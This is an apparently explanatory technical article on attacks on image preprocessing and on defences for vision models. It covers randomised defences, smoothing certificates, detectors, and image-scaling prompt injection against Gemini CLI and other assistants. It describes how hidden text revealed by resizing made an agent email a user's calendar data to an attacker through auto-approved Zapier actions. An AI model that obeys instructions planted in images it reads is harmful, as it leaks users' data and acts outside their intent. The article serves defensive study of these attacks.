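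The defence reduced accuracy only slightly. With it, the four test networks correctly classified 97.3% to 99.3% of 5,000 photographs that they had all classified correctly without it. It also seemed to stop strong attacks. DeepFool, which makes many small adjustments to an image, reduced Inception V3's accuracy to 0% without the defence but only to 98.3% with it. Combined with a model trained on attacked images, the defence came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

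The researchers tested only attackers that either ignored the random steps or prepared for patterns chosen in advance. They did not test an attack on all 12,528 patterns, which they considered "computationally impossible".

Athalye and colleagues got around this with a method called expectation over transformation, which aims for success on average. At each step, the attacker draws a few random patterns, computes the gradient under each, and moves the image in the average direction. This is valid because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

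∇E[g(t(x))] = E[∇g(t(x))]

Here g is the model's score for the answer the attacker wants, t is a random transformation, and E is the average over all transformations. A sample of 30 patterns estimates that average about as well for a trillion patterns as for 12,528, just as an opinion poll's accuracy depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the country's size. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that an exponentially large set of random choices may not make attacks exponentially harder. The method reduced accuracy to 0% against random resizing and padding, with changes of at most 8 brightness levels.

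Averaging over many random draws at each step turned out to be unnecessary. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues repeated published attacks on five random defences with a single random draw per step, and the attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. Against random resizing and padding, they succeeded every time with 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. A gradual attack draws a new pattern at every step, so its many small steps already average over the patterns.

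Adding randomness to older filters gave no lasting protection either. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested three randomised defences, including a randomised version of feature squeezing, and adaptive attacks defeated all of them.

### Stable answers or protection

Larger random changes make attacks harder to design. BaRT, a defence that draws on 25 kinds of transformation with random settings, lasted three years before researchers broke it. But large random changes also cause a model to make mistakes on ordinary images, so developers have to train it to give the same answer regardless of the change.

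Gao and colleagues show that this training removes the protection. If a model gives the same answer for x and t(x) under every transformation t, it is as easy to fool with the defense as without it.

They illustrate the trade-off with a classifier that sorts single numbers. One class averages −1 and the other +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier uses the number's sign. The defence first adds a random amount that averages 1, which pushes many members of the negative class above zero. The table gives the results of their formulas for a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move each number by 0.5.

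| Classifier | Correct without an attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random shift | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Random shift, with the cutoff adjusted to suit | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The last column shows the researchers' measure of robustness, which rises when the random shift makes the classifier less accurate and falls again as the classifier regains accuracy. They prove that this always happens in their simplified setting, and they saw the same pattern in experiments on photographs when they retrained models on randomly transformed images.

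The middle column shows that the random shift never increases the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. The shift raises the survival rate only because it turns many of the fragile correct answers into errors before the attack begins.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that averaging a model's output over a random transformation produces a deterministic classifier, and that a fair test has to include attacks on that average. A defender who takes a majority vote over enough random draws to get stable answers has therefore built another fixed model.

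In conference slides on the 2022 work, Gao acknowledges that random defences still make attacks harder for someone who can see only the model's answers. This may slow down an attacker who has to pay a commercial service for each attempt.

### When a random choice does help

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot et al., 2020) gives a theoretical argument for randomization. Suppose an attacker can always fool either of two classifiers alone, but no single change to an image fools both. If the system picks one of the two at random for each image, any attack succeeds at most half the time.

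Their theorem concerns an attacker who is penalized for larger changes. It involves one classifier, the best attack on it, and a second classifier that does best against that attack. Using the second classifier for a small random share of inputs gives a strictly lower risk of error than using the first alone, even after the attacker adapts to the mixture. The theorem doesn't quantify the reduction.

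This is consistent with the failure of random resizing, because all 12,528 patterns feed the same network and one change to the image can fool it under nearly all of them. The benefit depends on having alternatives with different weaknesses. The slides for *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* likewise suggest combining unrelated models, separate patches of the image or different types of input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attacked a series of defences and similarly found that randomness rarely helps unless the design has a principled reason for it.

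Randomly choosing between area scaling and Pillow's bilinear filter for downsampling would probably add little security. Both preserve broad patterns, so the same coarse change would pass through either.

### Hiding the filter

Secrecy is the other way to deny the attacker a known target. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes hiding the preprocessing step behind obfuscated logic and a key, which it claims would make the step nearly impossible to approximate. But secrecy helps only if there are enough plausible alternatives. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that the common preprocessing choices are few enough for attackers to approximate. It proposes encrypting each file in 16-byte blocks with a secret key before the model receives it.

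A key makes guessing impractical, but encrypting photographs, much like hashing them with SHA-256, would give the model dissimilar inputs for nearly identical pictures.

To keep the picture recognisable, a secret downsampler has to combine nearby pixels with weights that sum to about one. This leaves fewer possible secrets and lets an attacker learn more from each probe. Xiao and colleagues needed only 150 images to cover 600 possible settings.

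### What repeated queries reveal

Hardt and Woodruff's attack on hidden weighted sums works whatever the weights are. In their theorem, the system reduces a list of n numbers to r weighted sums, called a linear sketch. It must then use those sums to answer "short" if the list, treated as a vector, has length at most 1, and "long" if that length is at least B. Either answer is acceptable for lengths between 1 and B.

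For any B of at least 2, and any sketch with up to n − O(log(nB)) sums, where O(log(nB)) is at most a constant multiple of log(nB), the attack finds, with high probability, a distribution of inputs on which the system errs with at least some constant probability. The number of queries grows polynomially with r and B. The attacker needs at most r rounds and uses the answers from each to plan the next.

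A tiny case shows the weakness. If the only sum is a + b, the input (10, 10) gives 20 and the system answers "long". The input (10, −10) gives 0, so the system answers "short", although both inputs have a length of about 14. With many hidden sums, the attacker has to find such inputs statistically:

1. Submit random lists. The system tends to overestimate lists that happen to align with its hidden weights, because its sums capture more of them.
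2. Collect the lists that received the answer "long". On average, they align with the weights slightly more than other lists do.
3. Find the direction in which the collected lists vary most. With enough lists, this direction lies almost entirely within the space that the hidden weights span.
4. Draw new lists at right angles to that direction, with a little added noise, and repeat.

Each round removes one direction that the system could rely on. When few directions remain, the attacker can change a list's true length with little effect on the sums. The attack runs in polynomial time and works even against a system with unlimited computing power, so applying cryptography to the sums cannot stop it. This result does not apply to the robust hash functions by Boyle and colleagues, because they are not linear.

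Later research has worked out how many queries a system can safely answer. *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022) describes the trivial defence of using a new sketch for every query, so storage grows in proportion to the number of queries. *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* (2025) describes a better method that supports t queries with about √t sketches. It also reports that universal attacks exist for another task, counting the distinct items in a collection.

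Cohen and Stemmer's recent result, which gives a limit of about k² queries against k hidden sums, applies when the input has more than 40 numbers for each sum. For an image, that would mean a scaling ratio above 6.3 in each direction. For one colour channel of a 224 by 224 output, k² is about 2.5 billion. The limit is lower if the system has to be more accurate. When the permitted relative error is around 1/√k, or about 0.4% for that channel, the limit grows only in proportion to k.

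These theorems do not show that an attacker could break a secret image filter. They concern estimates of length, whereas a vision model returns labels or text, which reveal different information about the sums. The errors in the theorems also resemble hidden omissions, because a large change to the input has little effect on the sums. To hide an insertion, an attacker would need to know how each change to the input alters the output picture, and can't work that out from the space that the weights span alone. However, an attack on a real downsampler may need far fewer queries than the theorems allow, because the downsampler is one of a small set of local filters.

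### Randomised smoothing

One random method has a guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common answer. They draw the noise for each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The final answer cannot change if the attacker moves the image by less than

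R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The guarantee works because adding noise makes two nearby images harder to tell apart. Moving the image by a distance d can reduce the probability of the leading answer from p_A to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d / σ). In the example, a move of 0.64 could reduce the leading answer's probability from 90% to 50% and raise the runner-up's from 10% to 50%. Any shorter move leaves the leading answer ahead. This holds even if the attacker knows the model, the noise level and the method, so it doesn't depend on secrecy or on gradients being hard to compute.

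But a radius of 0.64 is very small for an image. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, each value can change by only about 0.4 of a brightness level. An attacker who changes every value by 8 levels moves the image by about 12.2, which is 19 times the radius. Replacing the image with one that differs by 100 levels everywhere moves it by about 152. If only one colour value changes, the guarantee covers a change of up to 163 levels.

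Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 128 brightness levels, which would make small print illegible. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of ImageNet images within a radius of 0.5, which corresponds to about a third of a brightness level per value.

The computed certificate is also probabilistic, because software has to estimate p_A and p_B from a sample of noisy copies. It guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify regions around attack images in which the smoothed classifier keeps giving the wrong answer. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to regions of other shapes and research showing the method's limits.

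### From the small image to the large one

If the system adds noise after downsampling, the certificate applies to the small image. It carries back to the large one through the downsampler's operator norm, written ‖M‖, which is the largest factor by which the downsampler M can multiply the length of a change:

|MΔ| ≤ ‖M‖ × |Δ|

A change of length less than R / ‖M‖ in the large image therefore changes the small image by less than R. Nearest-neighbour scaling has an operator norm of 1, because an attacker can put the entire change into the pixels that the scaler copies. Area scaling at a ratio of β has a norm of 1/β. If every pixel in a β by β block changes by c, the length of the change is βc in the large image and c in the small one, and no other change of the same length has a larger effect on the small image.

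The table applies this to an 896 by 896 source, a ratio of 4 and the radius of 0.64.

| Downsampler | Operator norm | Radius on the large image | Root-mean-square change allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 levels |
| Bilinear with a fixed width of 2, centred midway between pixels | 1/2 | 1.28 | 0.21 levels |
| Area | 1/4 | 2.56 | 0.42 levels |

Area scaling preserves the full guarantee per pixel, while nearest-neighbour scaling divides it by the scaling ratio. At a ratio of 4, the guarantees differ by a factor of 4, as the two methods did in the earlier example of an 8-level change.

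The calculation assumes that the software keeps fractions after averaging. Many programs round the small image to whole brightness levels, so a tiny change in an average can become a full level. At a ratio of 4, each average is a multiple of 1/16. If the fractions are evenly spread, an attacker can flip the rounding of one value in eight by changing a single source pixel by one level. Flipping about 18% of the values moves the small image by 0.64 but requires a change of only about 0.73 in the large image, well inside the supposed radius of 2.56. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to pass the unrounded averages to the smoothed classifier.

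## Attacks on deployed assistants, and safeguards outside the filter

An attacker can still get a hidden message through preprocessing that uses randomness, secrecy or smoothing. The harm the message does then depends on the rest of the system, especially on what the model can do without approval and whether anyone sees the input it received.

### Hidden text in working products

In 2025, Trail of Bits used image scaling to pass hidden written instructions to Genspark, an AI agent, and to five products that give access to Google's Gemini models: Gemini CLI (a command-line assistant), Vertex AI Studio (a web tool for developers), the Gemini website, the Gemini API and Google Assistant on an Android phone.

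The team first had to work out which algorithm and library each product used. It made test images containing checkerboards, concentric circles, horizontal and vertical bands, slanted edges and moiré patterns, which expose different flaws. At a scaling ratio of 4, for example, a checkerboard of one-pixel squares becomes solid black or solid white under nearest-neighbour scaling but uniform grey under area scaling. False bands along an edge suggest a kernel with negative weights, such as bicubic. The team could usually learn enough from the patterns to choose a suitable attack.

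Trail of Bits also released Anamorpher, a free tool that builds attack images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Its bicubic attack starts with a picture that has a large dark area. The tool brightens the heavily weighted pixels there so that the background turns red after shrinking. It leaves the pixels that will form the letters almost unchanged, so the model receives black text on a red background.

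The full-size picture stays dark because of how the kernel weights its pixels. In OpenCV's bicubic scaling at a ratio of 4, the four central pixels of each block have a weight of about 0.35 each. In a black area, raising their red value to 71 gives the output pixel a red value of 100, although the block's average red value is only 18.

Trail of Bits calls the weakness widespread but gives no success rates. Its demonstrations show that the attack was possible in these products in August 2025, but not how reliably it worked.

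### What resizing did and what permissions did

The most serious demonstration, against Gemini CLI, stole calendar data in five steps:

1. The user connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that can operate other applications, such as calendars and email.
2. The default configuration for Zapier's connection marked it as trusted, so Gemini CLI approved every Zapier action automatically.
3. The user gave Gemini CLI an image that looked harmless.
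4. Resizing revealed the hidden instructions to the model, and the program showed no preview.
5. The model followed the instructions and used Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

Resizing hid the instructions from the user, and automatic approval let the assistant follow them and send the user's calendar data to a stranger. An attacker could still have tried to deliver the same instructions in a document, a web page or a hybrid image if the resizing flaw had not existed. If the assistant had needed approval, the user would have had a chance to refuse the unexpected request.

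The permissions were therefore the more general weakness. Trail of Bits notes that earlier prompt injection attacks, which plant instructions in material a model reads, had already stolen data or run code through assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. But agents don't always obey the instructions they read. In the web-page experiment described earlier, they often reported the hidden phrase but rarely did what the attacker wanted.

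Google's response is available only second-hand. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a news summary for investors, Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its default configuration, because the attack succeeds only if users override safety settings. This fits Trail of Bits' account, in which the automatic approval came from the default settings for Zapier, not from those of Gemini CLI alone. But users who follow the standard setup for a connection may not realise that it has turned off a safeguard. Google's response also addresses only the theft, not the mismatch between the two images.

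### An attack that learns from the model's answers

Anamorpher computes an attack image once, from the resizer's weights. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) instead proposes adjusting the image repeatedly based on the model's answers. The method adds slight random noise to a large image, submits it to the model and scores the result. A successful manipulation earns 10 points, with small deductions for visible change and for low confidence in the model's answer. The method then alters the noise and tries again, up to 50 times.

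They tested two ways of choosing the next alteration on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 trials each. Hill climbing, which keeps a change only if the score improves, succeeded in 87 trials. A genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates a population of candidates, succeeded in 91.

These figures are weak evidence about image scaling. The experiment covered one model and 20 images. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, which matches neither result, and compares it with 32.1% for attacks that do not adapt. It also reports a drop of more than 45% in the accuracy of multi-step decisions. The results section includes neither the comparison nor the drop.

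The reported call counts and running times are also inconsistent. Hill climbing took an average of 23.4 rounds but only 12.5 calls to the model, even though each round requires an answer from the model. At the stated average of 26 seconds per call, 12.5 calls would take 325 seconds, but the reported average time was 127 seconds.

A more basic problem is that the test doesn't isolate the effect of resizing. The published procedure shrinks the image before sending it, so the attack may have targeted the researchers' own resizer and not Google's. The scoring also doesn't require the full-size image to be harmless, so an ordinary adversarial example would count as a success. The researchers' example size, a colour image of 4368 by 4368 pixels, has about 57 million values, and a few dozen scores provide very little information about how to change those values to hide a sentence.

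Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible but did not test this on people. The root-mean-square change averaged about 22 brightness levels for hill climbing and 18 for the genetic algorithm. The largest was 56 levels, or a PSNR of 13 decibels, which would have failed the lenient 15-decibel test from the 2020 study of scaling attacks.

The joint attack on Tencent's service showed that an adaptive attack on a deployed resizer is still plausible, but *Chameleon* adds little reliable evidence of how well such attacks work against current assistants.

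### Size limits

Trail of Bits recommends that systems avoid downscaling and limit the dimensions of uploads instead. If the model receives the uploaded pixels unchanged, an image-scaling attack has no second picture to reveal. OpenAI's "original" setting comes close to this.

Avoiding downscaling by limiting upload dimensions isn't always practical. Trail of Bits expects scaling attacks to be a worse problem on phones and other small devices, where models more often require a fixed input size and the standard tools have poor downscaling algorithms. On a server, full-size images take more computation to process, and a strict size limit would reject many ordinary phone photographs.

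A limit may also just move the resizing elsewhere. If an app automatically shrinks a photograph to meet the limit, the hidden text appears inside the app, where the user still doesn't see it. If the user shrinks the photograph instead, the text appears before the upload, and the user has a chance to notice it.

A size limit also doesn't help when people and models interpret the same pixels differently. Adversarial examples still work at full size, and so does text that a person reads easily but a model misses.

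### Previews

If a system has to transform an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user exactly what the model receives, including in command-line and API tools. In the test, Vertex AI Studio displayed the large image while the model received the small one.

A preview of the downscaled image would have shown the black text on red to anyone who looked. But many systems process images with nobody watching, such as an agent that opens web pages or a program that sorts thousands of uploads overnight. A preview can also mislead if the interface shrinks it again to a thumbnail. Even an accurate preview doesn't reveal an adversarial example, because the image looks normal to a person at the size the model uses.

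### Confirmation of sensitive actions

Trail of Bits considers secure system design the strongest defence. In particular, text in an image should not be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. Requiring confirmation works regardless of how the attacker hid the text, so it also covers hybrid images and future scaling attacks.

Confirmation can fail because the user approves requests out of habit, or because approval has been switched off, as in the Zapier configuration. It can also fail because the interface does not show what the program is doing. SC Media reported a separate flaw, fixed in July 2025, that let Gemini CLI run commands and send data out without showing the commands in its output.

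Automated systems run without a person to approve each action, so they depend on fixed lists of permitted actions, which can also be flawed. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes ways to bypass Gemini CLI's folder-trust and permitted-tool checks. Bypassing them could let an attacker run code. The fix changed how the program determines which folders to trust when it runs unattended.

Requiring users to confirm an assistant's actions protects calendars and bank accounts, but it does not prevent harms that come from a wrong answer alone. A hidden picture can still make a moderation system approve a forbidden image or make an assistant describe a document incorrectly.

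### Detecting an altered image

A detector examines each upload and rejects or flags suspicious ones. In their 2023 study of detection, Quiring and colleagues give several reasons to use one even where a safe downsampler exists. A detector can reveal that an attack is under way and help identify the attacker. It can check a collection of training images once, which may take less computation than using a slower downsampler every time. It can also protect a proprietary system whose resizing code the operator can't change.

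*Decamouflage* combines three tests:

1. Shrink the image, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. An ordinary photograph becomes blurry but keeps its subject, whereas an attack image turns into the hidden picture.
2. Replace each pixel with the darkest value in its neighbourhood and compare again. This tends to bring out the hidden picture.
3. Convert the image to spatial frequencies and count the bright points near the centre. An ordinary photograph usually has one. The regular grid of altered pixels in an attack image adds more.

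The image fails if at least two tests flag it. The first two tests compare images using either the mean squared difference between pixels or SSIM, which measures how well local brightness, contrast and structure match. The researchers set thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, with 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 attack images.

| Test | Attacks missed | Ordinary images flagged |
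|---|---|---|
| Shrink and enlarge, mean squared difference | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Darkest neighbour, SSIM | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Bright points | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Majority vote | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers set these thresholds using examples of the attack. When they used only ordinary images instead, the vote missed 0.3% of attacks and flagged 0.1% of ordinary images. The whole process took less than 174 milliseconds per image on a personal computer.

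Even a low false alarm rate can overwhelm an operator if attacks are rare. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million ordinary images a day would flag 1,000 of them. If the service also received ten attacks that day and the detector caught them all, about 99% of the alarms would still be false.

### Looking for peaks in the right place

The defender knows the scaling ratio, so they know where an attack's traces should appear in the image's frequency spectrum. When a downsampler reduces 896 pixels to 224, the attacker alters pixels at intervals of four. This pattern repeats 224 times across the image, so it produces peaks at 224 and 448 cycles. In general, the peaks appear at multiples of the output width and height.

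The 2023 study describes two tests based on this. The peak-spectrum test averages the strength of the frequencies around the expected positions and ranks that average against the image's other frequencies. A high rank suggests an attack. The peak-distance test divides the frequencies into sections, finds the strongest peak in each and measures its distance from the expected position. A short distance suggests an attack.

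Another new test works directly on the pixels. It uses the selective median filter to repair the pixels that the downsampler reads, then compares the repaired image with the original. A variant for small alterations divides the images into patches and looks for a patch that differs unusually from the rest.

The researchers used 585 attack images for each combination of library and algorithm, and 585 ordinary ones. They used half the images to set each detector's threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, then tested the detector on the other half. Some attacks replaced the whole picture, others blended in the hidden picture at 30% strength, and a third type added only a black box covering less than 0.5% of the shrunken image. This box can serve as a backdoor, a mark planted in training images so that the model later gives a chosen answer whenever the mark appears.

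| Test | Accuracy, whole picture | Accuracy, 30% blend | Accuracy, small box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100.0% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Median repair, SSIM | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Shrink and enlarge, PSNR | 98.5% | 60% or less | 49.7% |
| Median repair by patches | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Darkest neighbour, SSIM | 85.2% | 60% or less | 49.8% |
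| Bright points, as in *Decamouflage* | 50.0% | 60% or less | 50.0% |

Half the test images were attacks, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 50% accurate, and the accuracy figures make the results for the small box look better than they are. With false alarms at about 1%, the peak-spectrum test's accuracy of 89.8% means it caught about 81% of the attacks. The patch test caught about 54%, although the study describes the pixel-based methods as catching at least three in four.

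Counting bright points scored 98.9% in the *Decamouflage* experiment but only 50% on the different collection of images used here. It raised no false alarms, so the 50% score means it caught none of the attacks. Quiring and colleagues point out that ordinary photographs can also produce bright points, for example from the bars of a car's radiator grille. That would explain false alarms, but not missed attacks.

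### When the attacker knows the detector

The frequency tests rely on traces that an attacker can hide. The attacker weakens the frequencies around the expected positions to defeat the peak-spectrum test, and adds false peaks elsewhere to defeat the peak-distance test. The table gives the results for moderate versions of both attacks.

| Hidden change | Attacker's adjustment | Detector's accuracy | Attack still worked | PSNR against the source |
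|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | None | 99.9% | 100% | 23.5 dB |
| Whole picture | Expected peaks cut to a fifth | 63.1% | 83.7% | 18.0 dB |
| Whole picture | False peaks added | 61.9% | 99.3% | 19.4 dB |
| Small box | None | 87.1% | 77.6% | 43.7 dB |
| Small box | Expected peaks cut to a fifth | 48.5% | 77.4% | 34.4 dB |
| Small box | False peaks added | 33.0% | 82.7% | 22.8 dB |

The rows without an adjustment show the peak-spectrum test. The lowest accuracy, about 33%, appears to be the score for catching no attacks. If so, about two-thirds of the images in this experiment were attacks, and false peaks made the small box completely undetectable to the peak-distance test. The false peaks also reduced image quality by lowering the picture's brightness and contrast.

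The researchers argue that the pixel-based tests withstand adaptive attacks by design. Enlarging an image uses every pixel, so if shrinking has revealed a hidden picture, it will remain after enlargement. They also argue that the median-repair test is robust because it relies on the selective median filter, which an attacker could defeat only by visibly altering the surrounding pixels. These arguments are reasonable for a whole hidden photograph, but the researchers did not test them with new attacks. They acknowledge that an attacker might defeat the patch version by spreading a mark over several patches.

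It also excludes attacks that hide an adversarial example instead of a recognisable picture. Gao and colleagues had already evaded all three *Decamouflage* tests with such images.

The researchers recommend combining frequency and pixel tests so that an attacker has to defeat both kinds. A majority vote of four tests made no errors on whole-picture attacks, but those attackers did not adapt. In the adaptive experiments, attackers targeted the frequency tests one at a time.

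All these detectors check for signs that someone altered an existing photograph at particular pixels. Generated scenes with words hidden in their coarse structure have no such grid of altered pixels. Shrinking and enlarging such a scene removes its fine texture, but it does the same to an ordinary photograph of a forest, so the loss of texture is not evidence of an attack.

### Comparing the text at different sizes

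ScaleGuard, the detector from Zhao and colleagues, looks for a change in what the image says instead of a suspicious pattern of pixels:

1. It reads the text in the image at 512 by 512 pixels.
2. It shrinks the image to 256, 128 and 64 pixels, each with area, bicubic and Lanczos scaling, and reads the nine results.
3. It rejects the image if text that was absent from the full-size view appears consistently in the smaller ones.

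Two settings in ScaleGuard control how many smaller views must agree and how closely their texts must match. The researchers chose them on 30 attack images and 30 clean counterparts, allowing at most 5% of the clean images to fail. They then tested ScaleGuard on images with different background scenes, using the generated attacks that ordinary filters had not stopped.

| | Attack images | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Clean images rejected |
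|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of the detector | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 of 70 |
| Attacker adapted once | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 40 |

In the first test, ScaleGuard rejected 28 attack images and let through 17 of the 43 that would have worked. For the second test, the researchers collected eight images that had evaded the detector, trained the generator further on them and created new attacks. ScaleGuard rejected 11 of these and let through 6 of the 17 that would have worked.

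The fall from 24.3% to 15.0% occurred largely because the adapted attack was less successful even without a detector, so it does not mean that adaptation helped the defender. The training may have weakened the attack, or the second test's use of fewer background scenes may have lowered its success rate. Among attacks that would have worked without the detector, a similar share got past it in both tests (40% and 35%).

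One brief round of training on eight images is a weak test, because an attacker with more time could train against the detector repeatedly, as the researchers did against the reading model when they built the attack. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 15.0% figure runs from 5.0% to 27.5%. Under the exact-match judge, the success rate fell from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test and from 17.5% to 7.5% in the second. The second reduction was not statistically significant, since only seven attacks worked by that standard even without the detector.

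The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the samples are too small to rule out a rate that would cause problems for a busy service. At 95% confidence, finding none in 70 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and finding none in 40 with a rate of up to about 7%. The clean images were counterparts of the attack scenes. Screenshots and scanned documents would be a harder test, because a model may misread small print once the image is shrunk and report words that were not in the full-size version.

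ScaleGuard also can't detect instructions that are legible to the reading model at every size. A line of plain text that the user overlooks would produce consistent readings and pass.

The model must read each upload ten times. The nine small views together contain about as many pixels as the 512-pixel view, so if the model processes each view at its own size, it handles about twice as many pixels as in a single reading. If the system enlarges the small views first, as the researchers did when they measured attack success at 64 pixels, the model handles ten times as many. Zhao and colleagues did not report how long the check takes.
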